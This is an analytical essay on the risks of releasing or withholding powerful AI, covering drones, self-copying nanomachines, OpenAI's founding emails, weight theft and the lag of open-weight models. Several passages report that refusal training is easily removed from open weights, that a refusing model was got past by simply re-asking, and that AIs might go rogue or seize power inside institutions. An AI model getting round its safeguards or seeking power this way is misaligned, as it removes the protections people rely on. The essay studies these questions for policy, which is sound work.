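Russia launched more than 6,000 Shahed-type drones in July 2025. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2025) counted 89 civilians killed that month by long-range weapons, including missiles, so the drones killed at most one civilian for every 67 launched. At that rate, killing a million people would take 67 million drones and cost about $2.4 trillion.

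The harm is still terrible. All weapons together have killed almost 18,000 civilians in Ukraine since February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), including 372 in October 2026 alone. Drones also wreck power stations and send millions of people to shelters. But the total has built up over many thousands of attacks, and a drone that gets through does its damage once and does not make more drones.

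The Shahed is a poor guide to the weapon in the 2015 letter, though, because Russia aims many Shaheds at infrastructure and people can take cover. If a $500 quadcopter could find and kill one person, and half of those launched succeeded, killing a million people would take two million quadcopters and cost $1 billion. If they needed no pilots, one person could launch as many as he could buy, so the number of attackers would hardly matter. A government at war could build that many. A terrorist group would have to buy, arm and store two million drones without anyone noticing, which would give the police far more to find than a vial of virus would.

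Assassination is the main exception to this reasoning. The letter listed it among the tasks for which autonomous weapons would be ideal, and one death can have enormous consequences, as Archduke Franz Ferdinand's did in 1914.

Small drones are also harder to stop when launched from close range. A Shahed launched 500 kilometres away takes almost three hours to arrive, and the jet version about an hour and a half. A quadcopter that takes off a kilometre from a stadium can be there in a minute. Few cities outside war zones have radars and interceptor crews, and putting them at every school and market would be very expensive. Even if everyone had equally good AI, a lone attacker with a few drones would probably keep the advantage against an unguarded crowd. He could kill dozens of people, as attackers with guns and trucks already do, and Altman's comparison with ordinary crime would still hold.

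### Drexler's active shields

The argument over nanotechnology began with the idea of machines that, unlike drones, could copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build things, including other assemblers, by placing atoms precisely. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of material first.

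He warned that such machines might escape by accident or that somebody might use them as weapons. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes one of his examples, artificial plants that crowd out real ones with "an inedible foliage". The general danger became known as "grey goo".

Drexler proposed an "active shield" of tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous self-copying ones, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He also suggested keeping the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, or designing them to make useful things but not copies of themselves. These measures are quite different from giving everyone the technology and trusting the majority to contain the rest.

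Unlike a vaccine, a shield could make more of itself, so defenders would not have to wait for factories. But if both sides' machines double every 1,000 seconds, and the defenders start an hour late with as many machines as the attacker started with, they will stay outnumbered by about twelve to one. They could then win only if each of their machines destroyed many of the attacker's. A shield would therefore have to be in place before the attack, like the lamps and respirators that protect against a new disease.

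In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. The article warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species (Dixon, *Manifest Technology*, 2000). Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because individuals could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. He told Casey Walker in an interview that once somebody releases something that copies itself, the harm can go far beyond the scale of the original act.

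In his essay, Joy objected that nobody could build the shield in the time available, and that it would itself be dangerous because it might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies.

Joy's second objection is the stronger one. A shield would consist of self-copying machines deliberately spread across the planet, so a fault in the shield could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The objection about time depends on whether defenders or attackers get the technology first, which Joy could only guess. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called Drexler's idea "seemingly suicidal", but admitted it was easier to say a defense would fail than to propose one that would work.

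### Limits on self-copying machines

Machines that doubled every 1,000 seconds would soon run into physical limits. They would have to travel at more than 400 kilometres an hour to get from one side of the Earth to the other in two days. Machines in the middle of a growing mass would run out of material, so only those at the edge could keep copying themselves.

Freitas studied such limits in a 2000 paper. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it takes energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, so machines that copy themselves faster give off more heat. Freitas estimated that machines consuming the world's plants and animals slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. The extra heat from faster machines would make them easier to detect. He concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond.

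This makes Drexler's two days look very unrealistic, but it does not show that defenders would win. Twenty months of warning helps only people who can build something to stop the machines. Freitas's estimate also depends on how much energy the machines need, which nobody can measure because no such machines exist. Machines that harmed only one crop, or only people, could do enormous damage without producing much heat.

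Drexler himself came to think that accidental grey goo was a minor worry. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology factories need not contain any machine able to survive outside them, and that such a machine would be difficult to build and there would be little reason to build it. They were more concerned about ordinary weapons made in these factories. Their argument about grey goo is less reassuring when applied to the people Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, who might think building such a machine worth the effort.

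All of this remains theoretical. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a tiny machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without fingers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed the field and found no consensus on whether manufacturing with atomic precision is feasible, and little academic research directly on it. AI might help settle the question, and if it showed people how to build assemblers, it might show them how to build shields too. Nobody knows which would come first or cost more.

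Drones show that attackers can spend far less than defenders and still be unable to cause a catastrophe, because each successful attack does limited damage and defenders have time to find a cheaper defense. With nanotechnology, one successful attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but there are no prices to compare. Even for drones, the relevant prices were unknown in 2015, because the interceptors that later brought down a third of Russia's aerial targets did not yet exist.

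## Partial openness, and whether withholding AI would prevent the harm

Rob May's question of whether everyone should be able to build a nuclear bomb allowed only a yes or no, but an AI laboratory can release some of its work and withhold the rest. It can publish its papers but keep its finished programs, or release last year's model and hold back this year's. OpenAI's founders were discussing such limits before and soon after their announcement. If they never intended to give away the most dangerous AI, the nuclear comparison does not fit their plan, though it still applies to the argument they gave Levy.

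### What the founders meant to hold back

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, replied in a December 2015 interview that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything. He compared a dangerous discovery in AI to CRISPR, a cheap technique for editing genes.

Biologists had published CRISPR and tried to restrict only some uses of it. That same month, the organizers of a summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made such babies. Once a technique is public, restraint depends on everyone who can use it, so a laboratory that wants more protection has to withhold part of the technique.

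On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. He added that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He read the essay as arguing that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build an unsafe one. He did not dispute this, and wrote that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything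 was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

After Musk sued OpenAI, the company published his exchange with Sutskever on 5 March 2024 as evidence that Musk had never expected it to open-source its most advanced AI. The main text of its post quoted the part about becoming less open but left out the sentence about hard takeoff, which Willison (2024) quoted the next day. Hassabis's name stayed secret longer. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the released messages, shows his email with the sender blacked out. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces a copy from Musk v. Altman that names him.

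Hassabis was not a neutral critic, because he ran the laboratory with the most to lose from OpenAI's plan. But the essay he sent was written by a blogger who didn't own a laboratory. Sutskever had good reason to find a flaw in it and apparently found none worth mentioning.

Sutskever's summary covers only the accident version of the objection, in which an unsafe AI takes off. He does not consider an AI that obeys an owner who wants to kill people. He therefore concedes a good deal to Alexander without examining whether defenders can stop an attacker with equally good AI.

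Brockman still relied on that premise in March 2016, when a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes his draft answer, which Musk approved. Brockman wrote that giving away all the research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. In reply to another question, he wrote that many agents with similar abilities could keep a bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers.

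Those two answers are hard to combine. If OpenAI keeps its most dangerous technology to itself, the well-meaning majority will not have it when a bad actor builds or steals something similar. The founders could answer the nuclear objection by saying they would withhold the most dangerous systems, but then their argument for wide distribution would no longer apply to the systems people feared.

### Judging each kind of openness separately

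In 2016, Bostrom and Krakovna each tried to specify more exactly what a laboratory should share. Bostrom described openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. Even the most open company of the time could have gone further, for instance by installing webcams so that outsiders could follow its laboratory meetings. In August, Krakovna (2016) argued in *Clopen AI* that complete secrecy and complete openness both looked very bad, and that laboratories should agree on joint guidelines for what to publish.

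| What a laboratory could share | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Bostrom: share, unless they reveal too much else | They help everyone make AI safer |
| Goals and governance | Bostrom: generally share | Rivals who trust each other have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Bostrom: mixed | People can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Papers and data | Krakovna: share | Research needs them, and they rarely suffice to rebuild a program |
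| Code for the AI's objective | Krakovna: share | The public can check what the AI is meant to achieve |
| All the code needed to run an advanced AI | Krakovna: do not share | Anyone with enough computing power could run it |

Krakovna's proposal to publish the objective but not the rest of the code suits a program whose goal fits in a few lines. It is harder to apply to deep learning, where an AI's behaviour depends on its training data and billions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell its aims by reading the code. Her other distinction, between papers and code, has weakened because AI that writes software makes it easier to turn a paper into a working program. She also pointed out that it is difficult to verify what a company is really sharing.

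Bostrom considered a project that starts open and closes at the right moment, which is what Sutskever had in mind. Such a project could gain the early benefits of openness and avoid the later drawbacks. But the main reason to favour openness was to prevent a monopoly, and a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing anything. Bostrom also noted that starting closed keeps more options available if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse.

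He suggested other ways to make sharing credible. Developers could own stock in one another, start joint ventures, or endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve the common good. A company that expects to profit from its rival's success has less reason to skip safety tests in order to win. These measures could reduce the pressure to race without anyone publishing code that a malicious person could use.

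In the most common form of partial openness today, which neither proposal discusses, companies let the public use a model over the internet but keep its weights on their own computers. In 2024 OpenAI presented such access as part of its mission, pointing to a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used every day. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, companies that keep their weights can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw a model. They lose those options permanently when they publish the weights.

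Hosted access lets many defenders use powerful AI without giving attackers a copy to run in private. It also makes defenders depend on the hosting company's judgment. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

### Fewer attackers and more time

Withholding AI makes the most sense for attacks that defenders cannot stop even with the same AI, because each new user then adds a potential attacker and very little protection. When defenders can keep up with attackers, as they may for software that owners update promptly, withholding AI also deprives defenders of a useful tool.

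The benefit of restricting access can be large. If ten million people could make a catastrophic disease, and between them tried ten times a year, restricting the ability to 10,000 of them would reduce that to an average of one attempt a century. Vetting those people would presumably reduce the risk further.

Delay is valuable when people use it to build defenses. Suppose that once an AI is public, there is a 10% risk of catastrophe each year until a defense is ready, and that the defense takes five years to build. Releasing the AI now carries a total risk of about 41%. A six-month delay reduces this only to 38%, while a four-year delay reduces it to 10%. These figures assume that work on the defense starts now. If everyone waits for the release before starting, the delay postpones the 41% risk without reducing it.

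Even if no defense is ever developed, a delay can be worthwhile because people are safe for the extra years. But it then only postpones the harm, and its value depends on how long the secret lasts.

### Rediscovery and theft

One laboratory's restraint does little if others publish. If five laboratories are about to build the same dangerous AI and one publishes it, the AI is certain to become public. If that laboratory holds back but each of the other four independently has a 30% chance of publishing, there is still a 76% chance that at least one will. To bring that risk down to 10%, each of the four could have at most about a 2.6% chance of publishing.

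In July 2026, the national security publication Lawfare argued that withholding had already failed for some hacking abilities. It reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer thought such abilities could be confined to benign users. Lawfare agreed, because open-weight models had become extremely useful for several kinds of attack.

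Companies can also learn from each other's AI without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. In July 2026, many large technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. The letter defended distillation as a widely used technique, which surprised Willison (2026). A company that sells access to its model therefore gives its rivals some help in copying it, even if it never publishes any code.

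But a laboratory that rediscovers something may decide not to publish it. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) points out that training large models is extremely expensive and that publishing their weights almost certainly does not recover the cost. Laboratories publish for now because investors have put so much money into AI, openness brings prestige, regulation is lax, and OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. According to the post, a Chinese laboratory that overtook those two would probably not release its weights.

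That fits what the laboratories gain from publishing. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and so help Moonshot compete with its American rivals. This is a good strategy for a company that is behind, but the leader has more to lose by it, so commercial motives may keep the best models closed even without a law.

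Theft can spread a model despite those motives. In February 2023 the technology company Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. The leak was easy because Meta had shared the weights with many people. Weights that a laboratory shares with nobody are harder to steal, but they are still a file that can be copied.

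The size of that file gives the laboratory some protection. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a closed model of that size would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over six hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing data from the computers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the theft would take 32 days, long enough that somebody might notice it.

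Theft also would not necessarily undo all the benefit of secrecy. A government that steals a model will probably want to keep it secret too. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb, but they did not publish it. The number of organizations with the model might rise from five to six, which is bad but much less so than ten million people having it. Criminals who hoped to sell a stolen model, or activists who thought everyone should have it, would be much more likely to spread it.

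### The cost of leaving power with a few

The better withholding works, the longer a few people keep a power nobody else has. In 2015 Alexander thought the danger of such concentrated power too small to compare with extinction, and pointed out that the United States had mostly refrained from exploiting its nuclear monopoly. But that monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so his example is reassuring partly because secrecy failed.

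A company or government with an unmatched AI might be able to stop anyone from catching up. It could find its rivals' plans, break into their laboratories and defeat its political opponents without the loyal officials and soldiers that earlier rulers needed. Waltz's observation that one man alone does not make war might no longer be true for whoever controlled the AI.

How much this matters for Alexander's tradeoff depends on how bad a monopoly would be. If openness changes both risks by the same amount, and extinction is a thousand times as bad as a monopoly, a 0.1% chance of a fast takeoff with poor control is enough to make openness the worse choice. But if the monopoly became a permanent tyranny, and extinction were only twice as bad, that chance would have to be above 33%. Alexander could call the comparison lopsided only because he expected a monopoly to be tolerable or temporary.

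The founders feared a monopoly by DeepMind in particular. In a February 2016 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By late 2017, according to OpenAI, Musk himself wanted majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board, and the job of chief executive. OpenAI refused, saying that no individual should have absolute control. OpenAI published this account while it was fighting Musk in court. If the account is right, even people who set out to prevent a concentration of power may come to want that power for themselves.

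Bostrom also argued that if everyone can use the same algorithms, influence goes to whoever has the most computing power, which tends to mean existing governments, large companies and the rich. Secret algorithms may instead give influence to whichever small group happens to make a decisive discovery. Someone who trusts governments and voters more than AI companies therefore has a reason to favour openness. But if hardware were plentiful and only one idea were missing, openness could also favour small groups, as in his model of the lone researcher.

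Concentrated power can make accidents worse too. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that open models might go rogue and spread across the internet, but argues that they probably wouldn't gain much power that way. It presents AIs seizing power from inside influential institutions as the greater concern. An AI that already has access to a government's computers would need to do less to seize power than one hiding on rented machines.

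None of this shows that everyone should have every model. Several competing laboratories could hold the models, with governments able to inspect the laboratories and the public given hosted access. This would spread power more widely than a single owner would, though less widely than publication, and fewer people would be able to make a plague than if the models were published.

### Alexander's change of position

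In August 2026, more than ten years after his story of the bomb made from car parts, Alexander said he was neutral on open weights. The July letter had prompted him to write *Open Questions On Open Weights*. More than a hundred companies signed the letter, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and said separately that it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander noted that the industry expected open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

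He now takes the danger of concentrated power much more seriously. He writes that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, and that they might determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". There are other ways to stay free, but they are fewer and harder.

He is neutral mostly for tactical reasons. He still expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but he thinks a campaign for a ban would fail and would use up the political influence of people who worry about AI. He thinks they should state their prediction honestly and otherwise do nothing. He ends one passage with "if this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well". He gives three main reasons why open weights worry him less than OpenAI's original plan did, or why action can wait.

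### Running a model and building a better one

Alexander explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan because they did not yet know how much AI would depend on computing power and large-scale training. They imagined algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had one could become a leading laboratory. He writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that, in 2026, the owner of an open model can use it but not improve on it.

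Some people had foreseen this. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, March 2016) answered Alexander's essay by arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. Hibbard wanted the public to oppose secret projects of that size. Sutskever's unscrupulous builder also needed a great deal of hardware. But Sutskever was unsure how much hardware mattered, and in February 2016 he told Musk that AI was out of reach for lack of key ideas and that big clusters of computers were less important. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need vast computing power. Alexander's account of what people knew is roughly fair, though some of his critics were right about hardware.

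The point is a good answer to the accident version of the nuclear objection. A careless hobbyist with an open model cannot spend billions of dollars training its successor, so he is unlikely to set off a hard takeoff. The point is less reassuring about a careless government or large company, which can afford that training.

It does not answer the misuse version at all, since an attacker only has to run the model. About 35 rented chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a model the size of Kimi K3, at a total of about $105 an hour if each chip rents for an assumed $3 an hour. Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

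AISI tested open models on a 32-step simulated attack against a company's network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. It estimated that one long attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through because of its limited ability, not the cost. Computing power limits how many people a company can serve, as Moonshot found, but a single attacker needs only one copy of a model.

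Users can improve an open model to some extent by retraining it for a particular purpose. Alexander himself says that anybody could retrain one to hack all day. AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI simply asked again.

### A lead of six months

Alexander's second reason is that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years and will probably keep that lead. If the leading companies have safe AI by the time open models can seize power, that AI will have six months to warn people and prepare. After that, he expects the balance between offense and defense to favour humanity, but he does not say why.

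Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached those scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests, eight of them private. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured hacking ability, as AISI did.

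| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, best open model | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, best American open model | General | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8–10 months |
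| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Alexander's figure is about right for hacking and somewhat too high for general ability, unless the private tests are more accurate, which they may be because developers can train their models towards public tests. The lag has also varied more than he suggests. Raschka found that, on the day of release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

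A model that is close behind the leading models in general ability can still be far behind them at a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American evaluation of its hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. A general score is therefore a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will become publicly available.

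As Raschka points out, these measurements also leave out companies' unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer. A hidden lead helps the public only if the company lets defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

Six months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not nearly enough to install ultraviolet lamps in ten million rooms. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* hoped that open models would trail by a year or two, which it took to be the lag when it was published. If open models seemed likely to catch up, it proposed a mandatory period in which defenders could use a new model before its weights were released. Current measurements already put the lag well below a year or two.

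Attackers do not always need the best AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. The model did not have to find the flaws itself because the developers had published the fixes, which revealed them, before users received the fixes.

### Waiting for a smaller disaster

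His third reason is political. Citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face, Alexander argues that people hate preparing for a disaster but react fiercely, perhaps too fiercely, once one has begun. He therefore thinks campaigning in advance is worth the trouble only when waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a foreshock, would be too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of criminals with open models. He expects governments to ban open weights long before criminals bring down the internet.

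His own best counterargument on bioterrorism is that a huge attack may come without a small one first. He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

The reply about frequency has some merit. If AI made attempts three times as frequent, the chance of three years without one would fall from about 22% to about 1%. But this assumes that attacks take three years to go from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective. If they took only one year, the chance of no attempt in that time would again be about 22%, even at the higher frequency. Somebody would also have to recognize the attempt as a warning, and most past attempts killed nobody.

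His historical cases are less helpful than they look. Governments reacted strongly to COVID-19 only after it had spread around the world, and they still have not paid for the defenses that would stop the next pandemic. Artzi (2026) noted in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the break-in at Hugging Face came from a closed model, and complained that all sides were using the debate for their own ends. Hugging Face's chief executive took the incident as a reason to give defenders more access to AI. A foreshock may make people act without settling whether they should restrict open models or spread them. Any ban would also have to bind Chinese laboratories, which make the best open models.

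The greatest difficulty is that governments cannot recall a published model. Airlines could reinforce every cockpit door after the attacks of 2001, but a government that forbids the next release after an attack with an open model cannot remove the copies already on thousands of private machines. Their owners can keep retraining them and connecting them to better tools, so a model that could help with only a small attack when it was released may be able to help with a larger one two years later. Waiting for a small disaster before restricting releases is therefore safe only if no model already public by then can be made good enough to help cause a much larger one.
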